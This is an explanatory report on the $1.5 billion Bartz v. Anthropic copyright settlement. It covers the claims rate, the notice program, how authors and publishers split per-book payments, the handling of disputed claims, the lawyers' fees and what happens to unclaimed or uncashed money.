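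For the next four and a half months the count grew steadily, by about 1,400 works a day until mid-January and 1,600 a day after that. At that pace, about 59 percent of the works would have been claimed by the deadline. On April 10, after the deadline but before the new count came out, Writer Beware predicted that claims would not come close to covering the full list. It acknowledged in a May 2 update that it had been wrong.

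### How Alsup's worries changed the claims process

At the first hearing on the settlement, on September 8, 2025, Alsup said that in many class actions the members "get the shaft" because their lawyers stop caring once they agree on the money. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement (2)* (2025) reports that he demanded "very good notice" and feared a deal forced "down the throat of authors." Justin Nelson, one of the authors' lead lawyers, replied that he expected a high claims rate because the case was well known. Alsup wanted to see the claim form before approving anything and set a deadline of September 22, according to Fortune (2025).

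He also described a form that would require everyone who owned rights in a book to opt in. If one owner refused, the book would be out of the settlement, and owners who disagreed would go to state court. Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, said this would be unworkable and would leave authors and publishers suing each other for years.

The lawyers' plan no longer required every owner to opt in, so one owner's claim would be enough to trigger payment for a book. The lawyers listed a "high claims rate" among their goals, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Extensive Filing Describes Overwhelming Support Across Author/Publisher Community* (2025), and proposed a one-step process in which authors could file for themselves. A special master, not a state court, would settle disputes. One owner could still remove a book by opting out.

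This change probably raised the claims rate considerably. Under Alsup's first idea, a book with two owners would presumably have needed a form from each.

Alsup accepted the plan, with protections for owners who did not file. In the preliminary approval opinion of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he explained how each claim would help JND find more owners:

- The claimant names any other owners they know of, with contact details if they have them.
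- JND looks for current addresses and tells those owners about the claim.
- The other owners can then file their own claims, or correct the first one.
- If JND approves a claim that names several owners, it sends a check to each of them, including those who never filed.

The plan also set out what JND had to do if letters came back, emails went unopened, or claims fell "below expectation". Alsup took a low number of claims as evidence that the notices had not reached people. He had the lawyers remove wording that guaranteed payment, add the full release to the long notice, and make sure no notice discouraged class members from writing to the court.

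He also told the lawyers that their fees would depend on how much the class received. That would give lawyers a strong reason to look for claimants when unclaimed money goes back to the defendant. The incentive was weaker here because Anthropic gets nothing back, however few owners file.

Alsup also dealt with ClaimsHero, an outside law firm that advertised to class members. The parties reported that the firm claimed to help people file for payment, but that signing up actually opted them out of the settlement. Alsup held two hearings about this in November, and the firm stopped the advertisements and posted corrections on its website.

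### The notice program

JND used copyright records, publishers' files and writers' groups to find at least one possible owner for all but 86 of the listed works.

JND began sending letters and emails on December 1. By mid-March it had sent 419,985 letters and 293,515 emails, with some people receiving both. The envelopes carried an endorsement from the federal court so that they would not look like junk mail. Each contained a booklet of questions and answers and a bookmark listing the main choices and deadlines. The post office returned 71,159 letters, and JND had mailed 9,394 of them again by March 19. Delivery failed for 22,782 emails.

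In the end, notices apparently reached 85 percent of the people JND tried to contact. Martínez-Olguín compared the program's reach with a guideline from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, which considers 70 to 95 percent reasonable.

JND also advertised to reach owners it could not identify. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser reported more than 100 million ad impressions on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and Google's display network, plus 44.6 million reminders. An impression is one appearance of an ad on someone's screen, so one person can account for many. The ads were meant to reach 95 percent of class members at least once. JND also placed notices in *Publishers Weekly*, *Poets & Writers*, *The Chronicle of Higher Education* and several Canadian newspapers, and sent a press release to about 5,000 news outlets.

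By mid-January the lawyers had also communicated with more than 20,000 class members and run webinars, some with over 1,000 sign-ups. Lawyers who coordinated with publishers held six town halls for about 800 publishing representatives. JND estimated its expenses at about $15 million, or roughly $31 per listed book.

### Why the count jumped after March 19

The number of works claimed surged late because more people filed each day and each claim added more new works on average. If everyone in the April count had filed by March 30, JND received about 1,860 claims a day in the last eleven days, nearly three times the 670 a day it received over the previous nine weeks. New works per claim rose even more, from 2.4 to 8.6.

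The deadline probably accounts for much of the rise in daily claims, since many people put off paperwork until the last moment. Reminders may have helped too. JND mailed at least some reminder postcards on March 9, so the March count should include part of their effect. The Authors Guild says it made "an aggressive push" to get authors to file in time, but doesn't say how many responded.

Even together, these efforts are unlikely to explain most of the jump. If each of the 20,426 late claims had added 2.4 works, as claims did in the previous nine weeks, they would have brought in about 49,000 works and raised the claims rate to 65 percent. The late claims actually added about 126,000 more works than that, over a quarter of the whole list, because the number of works per claim rose.

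The best explanation for that rise is that the large class members the lawyers were still waiting for in March filed late, with very long lists. The number of new works per claim fell slightly between January and March, then more than tripled. Without such long lists, it should have kept falling, because as more books are claimed, a new form is more likely to list books that someone else has already claimed.

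Publishers had also been involved long before then. In mid-January, at least about 158,000 of the works for which they had given JND contact details were still unclaimed, close to the size of the late surge. This doesn't prove the two groups were the same works, and the lawyers have not named the late filers.

Publishers had little reason to hurry, since an early claim paid no more than a later one. A company with thousands of listed books also had to work out which rights it still held. But it had a strong reason to file eventually, because a publisher with 10,000 listed books could expect about $15 million even after giving half of each payment to the author.

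The size of the payment, about $3,000 per book, probably helps explain why the final claim rate was so high. Many people who wouldn't search for an old publishing contract to collect $20 will do it for their share of $3,000. But the payment's size cannot explain the timing of the surge, because owners had known the approximate amount since September 2025.

The effect of the December mailing is harder to judge. Owners claimed works at least as quickly in October, before any letters went out, as they did over the following two and a half months, so the letters produced no obvious surge. But the most eager owners had presumably filed first, and the pace might have dropped after that without the letters. The mailing probably mattered most to heirs and authors with no active publisher, and least to the large companies whose trade association was already working with the lawyers.

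### How the rate compares with consumer settlements

The Authors Guild compared the 91.3 percent claims rate with a rate of about 10 percent in a typical class action. The best evidence for such a figure is *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency. The commission ordered seven large settlement administrators to provide data, mainly on their biggest consumer cases from 2013 to 2015. Its staff ended up with data on 149 settlements.

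They could calculate a usable claims rate for 116 of these. The median was 9 percent, and the average weighted by number of notice recipients was 4 percent. Average rates were highest, at about 10 percent, where administrators had mainly mailed full notice packets, compared with 6 percent for postcards and 3 percent for email.

But the staff divided the number of claims by the number of people who were sent a notice. The same calculation for the Anthropic settlement gives 20 to 24 percent, depending on whether the total includes people whose notices bounced. That would put it in the top quarter of the commission's sample, which had rates of 19 percent or more, but not in the top tenth, which had rates of 34 percent or more.

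That is still a good result, though much less dramatic than 91 percent against 9. The measure is also somewhat unfair to the Anthropic settlement, because an author whose publisher has filed can get paid without doing anything, while a consumer in a settlement that requires claims usually has to file personally. The fairest comparison is probably somewhere between the two.

The lawyers made the same mismatched comparison in court. In March they compared the 54 percent of *works* claimed in this settlement with a case against a loan servicer, in which 9.26 percent of 9,374 *people* filed claims. The court in that case had called its rate higher than average.

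The commission's study provides little evidence about whether a $3,000 payment encouraged people to file. The commission's staff found no statistically significant link between payment size and claims rate, but the median payment in their sample was $69, and only about a tenth of the settlements typically paid $500 or more. The staff also could not control for how badly people had been hurt or how good the defendant's customer records were.

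Claims rates vary widely outside consumer cases. ChatGPT Is Eating the World collected examples ranging from under 1 percent in some securities cases to 99 percent in the settlement over 3M's military earplugs. Many thousands of people had already brought claims over the earplugs, so they did not need a letter to learn about the settlement.

### The 86 percent in Sierra

When an objector complained about the early turnout, Martínez-Olguín cited *Sierra v. City of New York*, in which 86 percent had filed claims. That settlement offered $21,500 each to people whom New York police had detained or used force against at a protest in the Bronx in June 2020. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Decision Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2023), 222 of 256 eligible people filed claims, and nobody opted out or objected.

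The *Sierra* rate counts people rather than works, so in one way it is more impressive than the 91.3 percent. The lawyers in *Sierra* could pursue individuals, which is impractical with half a million. They searched social media for missing class members and hired an investigator to hand-deliver notices to addresses linked to 18 people who had not filed.

However, the rate is probably a little too high. Police records identified most of the class, but about 40 people were added to the total only after they came forward. The 256 doesn't include anyone else who was detained without arrest and never heard about the settlement.

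### The Google Books settlement

The closest earlier case also involved authors and publishers, who sued Google for scanning library books without permission. The two sides proposed a settlement that a federal judge in New York rejected in 2011. While the deal was awaiting a decision, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that owners had claimed 1,107,620 books and that the deal covered about 10 million, which makes the claims rate roughly 11 percent.

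| Settlement | Claims rate | What the rate measures | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as reported in April 2026 | 91.3% | Works with at least one claim | About $3,000 per work |
| Anthropic, by the Federal Trade Commission's method | 20–24% | Claims per person sent a notice | About $3,000 per work |
| Median consumer settlement in the commission's study | 9% | Claims per person sent a notice | Median of $69 per person |
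| *Sierra v. City of New York* | 87% | Eligible people who filed | $21,500 per person |
| Google Books, 2010 | About 11% | Books claimed | At most about $300 per book |

The *Sierra* figure is 86.7 percent before rounding. The Google payment is calculated from Alsup's remark that $3,000 was ten times the highest amount offered for a book in that deal.

Publishers accounted for 71 percent of the books claimed in the Google case, according to EFF, although relatively few of them had filed. This supports the idea that a few large publishers can determine a claims rate based on the number of books. The authors' share is less clear. Cader (2010), in *What's Next, and More Factoids*, reports that Michael Boni, a lawyer for the authors, told the court that 40,000 authors had claimed 620,000 out-of-print books. But EFF's figure of 29 percent for authors comes to only about 320,000 books. Boni may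 have included books that publishers had claimed.

The smaller payment probably explains some of the gap between 11 and 91 percent. The Google count also came before the deal had final approval, when owners could not be sure of getting anything. About half of the 10 million books in the Google deal were out of print, and Google estimated that nobody would be able to find the owners of up to a million of them. The owners of books on Anthropic's Works List were unusually easy to find, because the list's registration and ISBN rules had excluded millions of other pirated books.

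## How authors and publishers divide the payment for a book

The settlement makes one payment for each claimed book, and the book's owners must share it. The *Plan of Allocation and Distribution*, which the authors' lawyers filed on September 22, 2025, sets the rules for dividing the payment. Judge Martínez-Olguín approved the plan and the settlement in July 2026.

JND first subtracts from the settlement fund lawyers' fees, expenses, awards to the named plaintiffs and a reserve for future costs, and divides the rest equally among the works with at least one valid claim. It then splits each book's payment among its owners. The exact payment per book depends on fees and interest, so the examples here use a round $3,000.

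### The default split and the exceptions

For a trade or university press book, claimants could choose the "Default Option", which splits the payment equally between the author side and the publisher side. Co-authors divide their half equally, as do co-publishers, according to the instructions in Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Allocation and Payment Summary Portal*, the web page where claimants review their shares. An extra author therefore reduces the other authors' shares but not the publisher's.

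A claimant whose contract calls for a different split could decline the default by ticking another box, entering percentages and submitting the contract or other evidence. The default applies only if everyone who files for the book accepts it. If the publisher chooses 50/50 and the author asks for 60 percent, they have a dispute.

Sole owners, such as self-published authors and authors whose rights have reverted, receive the whole payment. Educational books have no default split, so their owners have to work out their shares from the contract.

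| Book | Basis for the split | Each author gets | Publisher gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel with one author and a trade publisher | Default | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| History by two co-authors, from a university press | Default | $750 | $1,500 |
| Self-published novel | Sole owner | $3,000 | – |
| Textbook with one author, whose contract gives the author 10 percent | Contract | $300 | $2,700 |

When a book has separate British and American publishers, the default rule would have them split half the payment, so each would get $750 and the author would still get $1,500. One author, commenting on a Writer Beware post, had worried that if each publisher was due 50 percent, nothing would remain for the book's author.

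### Textbooks and other educational books

The plan defines "Education Works" as books from education publishers. These publishers specialize in works for teaching students and professionals, distributed through educational and professional markets. The Works List shows which books have this label.

The authors' lawyers left these books out of the default because they found no standard split that was widespread enough, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025). The Authors Guild explains that a novelist usually licenses particular uses to a publisher and keeps all other rights, while a textbook author often assigns the whole copyright and keeps only what the contract specifically grants, such as royalties. It adds that most trade contracts also cover how to divide money recovered from infringers, but very few textbook contracts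 do.

Many educational publishers have applied the book's royalty rate to the settlement payment. If the author earns 10 percent on sales, the publisher claims 90 percent of the payment. Writer Beware heard from authors at Wiley and Pearson whose publishers were claiming 75 to 90 percent. Some authors reported claims of 85 to 100 percent, according to the Textbook & Academic Authors Association's post *Next Steps in Bartz v Anthropic Settlement* (2026).

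The royalty rate is a defensible measure of what piracy cost an author who kept only the royalty and would have earned 10 percent of each lost sale. But a publisher pays for editing, printing and distribution out of its 90 percent, and it has no such costs on settlement money. An author can also look in the contract for a better comparison, such as a clause that splits licensing income more evenly. A publisher's claim to 100 percent is much harder to defend, because the plan treats a publisher as sole owner only if it holds all the rights and owes nobody royalties, or commissioned the book as work for hire.

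Some authors are contesting how their books are classified, because the classification affects their share. Wiley has treated its *For Dummies* guides as Education Works. A writer of many of the guides, commenting on Writer Beware's post, said that Wiley was claiming 90 percent and had defended the classification by citing the books' "instructive nature" and its own editorial investment. The writer replied that ordinary bookstores sell the guides, so they fall outside the educational and professional markets in the definition of Education Works.

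The author seems to have the better argument about the books, but the plan's definition depends first on what kind of company published them, and Wiley publishes textbooks. The definition covers instruction only for students and professionals, and it does not mention editorial investment. At $3,000 per work, the educational label could cost an author with a 10 percent royalty $1,200 per book. Another commenter reported that a novel had been changed from non-educational to educational, with the publisher claiming 75 percent.

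### When only one owner files

In April 2026 the Authors Guild told authors that those who had not filed would still be paid their share if their publisher had. The plan broadly supports this. Once one owner has filed and JND has notified the others, the plan works like this:

1. The other owners can file until the general deadline or for 70 days after the notice, whichever is later.
2. If an owner still doesn't file, JND calculates that owner's share from the form it already has and sends a check.
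3. If the owner hasn't cashed the check after 60 days, JND follows up and looks for other contact details. It also has to send at least one more check.
4. If the owner has not collected the money within 18 months of final approval, JND pays it to the owner who filed.

In the last step, authors and publishers who did not file have until about January 20, 2028, to collect their share. If a publisher files alone for a $3,000 book and chooses an even split, it first gets $1,500. It also gets the author's $1,500 if the author never collects it.

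JND was still sending notices to non-filers after the March 30 deadline. According to the final approval order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, JND mailed a "non-filing claimant notice" on April 29 to Donald Passman, the lawyer who later tried to opt out. An owner who received a notice sent that day could still file until July 8, 70 days later.

However, the default rules apply only when both the author and the publisher submit valid claims, a condition the Guild's assurance leaves out. If only the publisher files, the author's share depends on what the publisher entered. The author gets $1,500 if the publisher chose 50/50 and nothing if it claimed 100 percent. The plan bars owners who did not file on time from challenging the split. The same rule could hurt a publisher if only the author filed and claimed everything.

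If the claimed shares add up to less than 100 percent, JND has to find the missing owner. It pays the owners it knows and holds the remainder until it identifies the missing one.

The official settlement website gave more cautious advice than the Guild, warning owners that if they did not file, they might get less than the maximum or nothing at all. Penguin Random House told its authors to file if they wanted to guarantee they could be paid. If their publishers filed correctly, most authors who did not file should still get their money, but they gave up control over the amount.

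### The argument over the 50/50 default

The lawyers proposed the default after Alsup asked what would happen when several owners claimed the same book. Their filing called an even split the industry standard. Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025) reported that they made the split optional because it was not possible to review every contract.

Sources on both sides of the industry support the claim that an even split is normal. Jane Friedman's *Anthropic settlement*, an article in a newsletter for writers, describes an even split of infringement proceeds as common in publishing contracts. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, agrees that the default reflects contractual norms. Hachette told authors in its *Anthropic Settlement Claims Process FAQs* that it intended to accept the default in most cases. These sources are not a survey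 of contracts, but authors' groups would have had good reason to object if publishers normally received less than half.

The default also saves work, because claimants who agree on it don't have to produce a contract and nobody has to read and interpret hundreds of thousands of them. This helps authors who have lost their contracts. One commenter on Writer Beware's post had published a book in 2000, then moved house twice and left the original agent, and could no longer find the contract.

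Some authors resent giving up half of the payment. Lea Bishop, the law professor who objected to the settlement, argued that the money belonged to authors. The main counterargument is that publishers also own rights in these books, and that authors often agreed to split money from infringers equally. An author with a better contract can claim more, but needs evidence and may have to wait longer for payment. A contract that gives the author 60 percent is worth only $300 more than the default.

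In July, Writer Beware quoted a complaint from an author whose publisher, Bantam, had failed to register three of the author's books, which kept them out of the settlement. Bantam was still due half the payment for two books that it had registered. The author wanted Bantam to hand over that $3,000 to make up part of the $4,500 the author had lost on the other three. The plan offers no way to do this, because JND divides each book's payment separately and does not consider how the publisher handled other books. The author would have to ask Bantam for the money or rely on the contract.

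TAA, by contrast, complains that textbook authors were the only authors who could not choose a 50/50 default. The lawyers reasonably explained that textbook contracts vary, but a default would have given these authors a stronger starting position. A publisher that wanted 90 percent would have had to reject the default and submit its evidence, as any other claimant must. Without a default, the publisher could enter 90 percent and describe its reasons, and had to provide documents only if the author disagreed.

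### Mistaken claims in September 2026

Many authors first learned in early September what their publishers had claimed, when JND told all claimants who else had claimed their books and what percentages they wanted. JND also sent each claimant a claim number and PIN for logging in to the portal. Members could have requested the information about other claims sooner, according to advice from Rohit Nath, one of the class lawyers, reported in *Class Members in Anthropic Settlement Can Request Report on Their Claim* (Pawlak, 2026).

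One version of the notice confirmed that all the claimants agreed. The other told the recipient that the claimants had not yet agreed on how to divide the payment for at least one book. Within days Writer Beware had collected many reports of the same two errors:

- Publishers had claimed 50 or 100 percent for books whose rights had gone back to the author. Authors named more than two dozen publishers and imprints, and one author found such claims on 16 books.
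- Publishers had claimed 100 percent for books still in print, for which the author expected half. Authors named more than 20 publishers and imprints, including six university presses.

Much of this seems to have been carelessness rather than an attempt to take authors' money. Steven Zacharius, Kensington's chief executive, blamed a misunderstanding over how to fill out the bulk claim form and promised authors their 50 percent. George Sandison of Titan Books said the company had tried to remove reverted titles from its bulk claim and wanted to hear about any it had missed. Several authors said HarperCollins corrected claims on reverted books within days.

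On September 10, Writer Beware published an email from JND telling authors that certain publishers had meant to choose the default, and that JND was changing the publishers' claims to match. The form may have been confusing, since many publishers made the same mistake.

Another possible cause is a misunderstanding about authors who did not file. Under the plan, JND pays these authors directly. But a commenter on Writer Beware's post argued that if only the publisher had claimed a book, it had to claim 100 percent and pass on the author's half later. If publishers believed this too, their authors would have to trust them to forward the money.

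Authors who had not filed a claim were the least protected against these errors. JND sent the September notices to claimants, so an author who had relied on the publisher's claim might never have seen that the publisher had asked for the whole payment. Even an author who found out could not formally challenge the split, and the publisher would have to correct its claim.

#### Reverted rights

Some of the disputed claims on books whose rights reverted to the author may be valid. The Authors Guild says authors who got their rights back before August 10, 2022, should receive the full payment, though this depends on the contract. If the rights reverted later, the publisher may be entitled to a share, because it still held the rights when Anthropic copied the book. Writer Beware complained that nobody had made this clear before authors filed.

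The Guild's rule favors authors because it uses the later of Anthropic's two download dates. If Anthropic took a book only from LibGen, in June 2021, and the rights reverted to the author in January 2022, the author meets the Guild's test. But the publisher owned the rights when Anthropic copied the book, so it could argue for half the payment.

The Guild advised authors to upload the letter that returned their rights, or a record of asking for them. An author with neither could submit a signed statement, for example if the publisher had not sent a royalty statement in a long time. A book going out of print may not be enough to return the rights, because many contracts return them only if the author asks. The Guild has asked publishers to give up their claims on books that have not sold a copy in over ten years.

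#### Literary agents and strangers

Some authors also found their literary agencies listed as claimants, usually for 15 to 25 percent. Agents commonly take a commission on the income from a book they sell, but they don't own rights in it. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025) had already advised authors who had filed a claim not to let an agent file a duplicate.

Many of these apparent claims turned out to be errors. Michael Bourret of Dystel, Goderich & Bourret said that the agency had filed nothing and was not taking a commission on the payments. Another agent suggested that publishers had copied the agency's name from the contract clause that directs an author's income through the agent. The Guild says that an agent who is owed a commission must collect it from the author, not from JND.

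A few authors found that strangers had claimed their books. One found claims under the same unfamiliar name for 100 percent of each of the author's listed works.

### Corrections and the November cut-off

The notices gave claimants 30 days to resolve their differences, though class lawyers told TAA that this was "more a guide than a rule." By September 17, claimants had 60 days, until about November 2. If they still disagreed after that, JND was supposed to contact them and help them agree.

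In the portal, a claimant can choose the default split, propose other percentages or withdraw the claim. The claimant also marks each other listed owner as valid, invalid, a duplicate or unknown, and can upload documents. Even books on the "No Disagreements" page needed checking, because the Writer Beware post describes unexpected and unacceptable claims found there.

The system frustrated many people. Some could not submit their changes, and others made a correction but later found the old mistake still there. By November 5, Writer Beware had learned from Publishers Lunch that someone had to review every correction by hand. Nobody had explained this at the start, so claimants kept making the same corrections. In an October 23 filing, the class lawyers and Anthropic acknowledged that members kept asking about the portal and the splits, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026),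 a summary on a site that tracks AI copyright cases. They asked the judge to approve more instructions for the settlement website.

JND planned to update the portal on November 13 with every change it had received by November 2. If a claimant changed a book's allocation after November 2, JND would leave that book out of the first round of payments, even if the change corrected an obvious mistake. For books on the payment schedule, claimants had until November 20 to object and could submit objections only once.

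An objection from any one claimant delays payment to all of the book's owners. JND keeps the disputed money in the settlement's interest-bearing account until the owners agree or the Special Master decides. The delay puts some pressure on authors to accept less than they think they are owed, because they may need the money and a large publisher can easily wait for its share of one book.

In its November 23 update, the Authors Guild expected some delayed payments to go out in December. These were for books held up by simple errors, or by a disagreement between two publishers or imprints that did not affect the author's share. Authors and publishers who disagreed with each other could keep negotiating.

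The number of disputed works does not appear to be public. In their September status report, class counsel explained how JND would handle disputes but did not say how many there were. Writer Beware guessed that the problems were "big", based on how many authors had reported identical errors, but its readers are not a representative sample and publishers later fixed many of the claims. Better information may come from the accounting that Martínez-Olguín ordered the parties to file within 21 days of substantially completing the distribution. It must describe any significant or recurring concerns that class members have raised.

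### The Special Master

If owners cannot agree even with JND's help, the Special Master, Theodore K. Cheng, decides who owns rights in the book and how to divide the payment. He bases his decision on the law and the documents each side submits. Writer Beware complained in November that nobody had explained exactly how this would work.

Cheng's decisions cannot be appealed. In a November order, Alsup (2025) made them binding on "all claimants and potential claimants" to the book, including owners who never filed. He wrote that members had accepted this procedure by staying in the class. An appeal could easily cost more than the payment at stake, so few claimants would have benefited from the right to one. But without appeals, nobody can correct Cheng if he misreads a type of contract that covers hundreds of books.

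Two objectors, Ruden and Bishop, argued that the dispute process was inadequate because it left out authors' agents, and that Cheng would favor publishers. Martínez-Olguín replied that the court had carefully reviewed Cheng's credentials and his certification that he had no conflicts of interest before appointing him. She overruled both objections but gave no separate reason for leaving out agents.

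JND should not pay agents because, as the Guild points out, they own no rights. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since an agent who negotiated a contract may understand it better than the author. But nothing in the plan stops an author from asking the agent for help or for a copy of the contract. The Guild has also offered to represent its members before Cheng.

The judge's answer about conflicts deals with Cheng's own impartiality, but publishers may have another advantage. Because Alsup's order keeps the claim forms, evidence and decisions confidential, an author with one book will see only the decision about that book, while a publisher with many disputes can learn from each decision how Cheng interprets its standard contract. The Guild could partly offset this advantage if it represents enough authors with similar contracts.

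## What happens to the money for unclaimed books

Anthropic gets no money back for the books that nobody claimed. JND divides the settlement fund among the claimed works only, so every unclaimed book slightly raises the payment for each claimed one. In the lawyers' final count, from September 2026, owners had claimed 449,731 of the 482,460 listed works. The other 32,729 added about $208 to the payment for each claimed work, or about $93 million in total.

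Lawyers call such a fund non-reversionary because none of it reverts to the defendant. Many settlements work differently. In a reversionary settlement, the defendant pays in a fixed sum and takes back whatever is left after claims are paid. In a claims-made settlement, the defendant pays only the claims that arrive, so the advertised total is a maximum. Writer Beware points out that in other settlements, the excess goes to charity or the judge decides where it goes.

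The table applies each design to the Anthropic settlement. It assumes that each listed work was due $2,855, an equal share of the fund after lawyers' fees and costs but before interest.

| Type of settlement | Who benefits from the unclaimed works | Payment per claimed work | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reversionary, shared among claimed works (the actual deal) | Owners of claimed works | $3,063 | $1.5 billion |
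| Surplus to charity | A charity | $2,855 | $1.5 billion |
| Reversionary | Anthropic | $2,855 | $1.41 billion |
| Claims-made | Anthropic | $2,855 | $1.41 billion |

The rows differ by only $93 million because so few works went unclaimed. If claims had stopped at the 264,809 works counted in mid-March, a reversionary deal would have returned about $621 million to Anthropic. Such a deal gives a defendant a strong reason to prefer dull notices and difficult forms. Anthropic owed the same amount however many works were claimed, so it did not have that reason.

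Claimants stood to gain if fewer works were claimed. But each extra claimed work cost the owners of any other work less than a cent, so nobody had much reason to keep quiet about the settlement.

### How JND calculates the payment

The calculation has one step:

*payment per work = net settlement fund ÷ number of claimed works*

The net settlement fund is the $1.5 billion plus interest, minus lawyers' fees and other deductions. By the spring of 2026, every part of the formula was fixed or nearly fixed except the lawyers' fees and the number of claimed works, which both changed a good deal.

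In April, the Authors Guild calculated the sum using the deductions that the authors' lawyers had requested in March. In July, Judge Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed much smaller deductions in the final approval order.

| Deduction | Requested in March 2026 | Awarded in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' fees | $187,500,000 | $101,561,111 |
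| Litigation expenses | $2,779,950 | $2,635,197 |
| Reserve for future costs | $18,220,000 | $18,220,000 |
| Service awards | $150,000 | $45,000 |
| Total | $208,649,950 | $122,461,308 |
| Net settlement fund before interest | $1,291,350,050 | $1,377,538,692 |

Dividing each net fund by the successive counts gives the payment per work. These are calculations from published figures, and they leave out interest:

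| Works claimed | With the March request | With the July award |
|---|---|---|
| 264,809 (March count) | $4,876.53 | $5,202.01 |
| 440,490 (April count) | $2,931.62 | $3,127.29 |
| 449,731 (September count) | $2,871.38 | $3,063.03 |
| 482,460 (every listed work) | $2,676.60 | $2,855.24 |

In March some authors had reason to hope for nearly $4,900 per book. Late claims reduced that by about $1,945, and in April the Guild told its members to expect something close to the original $3,000. The Guild wrote, confusingly, that unclaimed works "are taken out of the settlement fund" before the calculation. JND leaves those works out when it divides the fund, but their money stays in the fund, and the Guild does its own calculation the same way.

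After the July order, the novelist Courtney Milan recalculated the payment per title using the April count and got $3,127.28, which Writer Beware reported. Veltman (2026) gave a similar figure, $3,100, in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, a story for the US public broadcaster NPR. Both figures are now slightly out of date because the 9,241 works that JND added between April and September lowered the payment by about $64.

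The same update reduces the amount that unclaimed works leave for the other owners. In April, 41,970 works were unclaimed. Each would have received $2,855 if every work had been claimed, so this left about $120 million for the other owners. With 32,729 works unclaimed, the amount is about $93 million.

The owners of claimed works share this gain in proportion to how many claimed works they have. An author who has one claimed book and splits the payment evenly with a publisher gains $104. A publisher with 10,000 claimed books on the same terms gains about $1 million.

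### Why the judge cut the fees

The fee cut added $191 to each payment compared with the lawyers' March request, almost as much as the unclaimed works added. The lawyers had originally requested 20 percent of the fund, or $300 million, which would have reduced the payment per work by another $250.

Federal courts in California often treat 25 percent of a settlement fund as the starting point for a reasonable fee. Martínez-Olguín decided that a percentage made little sense for a fund this large, because even 12.5 percent would be a windfall for the hours the lawyers had worked. She used the lodestar method, which multiplies the hours reasonably spent by the lawyers' hourly rates.

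The lawyers had worked 22,490.6 hours by December 1, 2025, and expected to work another 11,891 by February 2027. Their rates ran from $550 to $2,250 an hour. Multiplying hours by rates gave a total, called the lodestar, of $27,082,963. The lawyers requested $187.5 million, or 6.92 times the lodestar. Courts usually allow between one and four times the lodestar, to reward good results and the risk of earning nothing. Martínez-Olguín allowed 3.75 times, which is nearly $3,000 an hour, including the hours not yet worked.

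There is a reasonable case for a higher fee. The Guild, whose members pay the fee, called 12.5 percent "uncommonly low" for a class action and put the usual range at around 30 percent. Under the lodestar method, lawyers can also earn less for settling quickly because they work fewer hours. Martínez-Olguín answered that the multiplier already rewards a swift settlement. She also didn't raise the percentage for uncovering the full scope of the downloads, because she expected that of any adequate lawyer.

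Her comparison cases mostly support her decision. In a settlement over Facebook users' privacy, the court awarded 25 percent of the fund, which was only 1.99 times the lodestar. Lawyers for college athletes received 20 percent of a $1.976 billion fund, compared with 6.8 percent here. But the *Bartz* lawyers told her at the hearing that this fee was 3.3 or 3.4 times the lodestar, slightly less than the multiple she gave them.

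She also made smaller cuts to the class representatives' awards. They had asked for $50,000 each for sitting through depositions, traveling to hearings and helping to negotiate the settlement. She gave them $15,000 each because nothing suggested that they had risked retaliation by suing. Together, the three awards cost claimants ten cents per work.

Ten percent of the lawyers' fee, about $10.2 million, stays in the fund until they account for how the money was distributed. If they work fewer hours than they projected, the judge can withhold some or all of that amount. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that the lawyers also agreed to collect their fees in step with payments to class members. If those payments are delayed, most of the fees will be too.

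#### The firms that got nothing

Several law firms worked on the settlement without a court appointment to represent the class. Alsup had worried about these "add-on" firms drawing on the fund and ruled that only the appointed lawyers could collect fees. Martínez-Olguín followed that ruling and also refused to reimburse $340,000 that unappointed lawyers had paid toward the lawsuit's costs.

Two appeals followed in August, according to Writer Beware. One came from Publishers Coordination Counsel, a pair of firms that had signed an agreement with the class lawyers to represent publishers. The other came from the firm CDAS, which told the court it did not want to change the total fees.

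Payments to authors and publishers depend on the total fees. If an appeals court gives the excluded firms a share of the $101.6 million, the payment per work stays the same. If it awards them fees on top of that, each extra $1 million would reduce the payment by about $2.22 per work, so even a generous award would be a small loss to any one author.

A third appeal, filed on August 31, could have been more disruptive. A class member whose objection had failed challenged the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the fees. Her filing was in the wrong form, and the court told her to resubmit it. Milan warned that a valid appeal could delay payments substantially, but none of the three appeals stopped the first round, which began in November.

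### Uncashed payments and the final balance

JND excludes unclaimed works before it calculates the first payment, so no money is left over from them. Money can still be left over later if someone doesn't collect a payment or if JND sets aside more than it needs for costs.

If a book has two owners and only one collects, the uncollected share eventually goes to the owner who filed a claim, not back to the general fund.

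If a book's only owner doesn't collect a payment, there is no co-owner to receive it. This could happen if a self-published novelist filed a claim, then moved and never received the check. According to the settlement website's FAQ, as quoted by a commenter on Writer Beware's post, owners who can't be reached or don't respond "after reasonable notice efforts" forfeit their money. Martínez-Olguín's order has no separate rule for uncashed payments, so the money would most likely fall under her general rule for whatever remains after JND has paid all valid claims.

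The parties expect to redistribute the remaining money to class members unless doing so is economically infeasible. With the judge's approval, any final balance then goes to charity, though the order doesn't name one. This follows a doctrine called cy pres, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Under it, a court that can't get money to the people it belongs to should choose a use close to their interests.

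Whether a second round is feasible depends on how much is left. Two invented cases, using $3,063 per work:

- Sole owners fail to collect for 1 percent of the claimed works, or about 4,500 books. This leaves nearly $14 million, or about $31 for each of the other works. JND could reasonably send it out.
- Sole owners fail to collect for 100 books. This leaves about $306,000, or 68 cents per work. An author who splits that with a publisher would get 34 cents, less than the cost of mailing a check.

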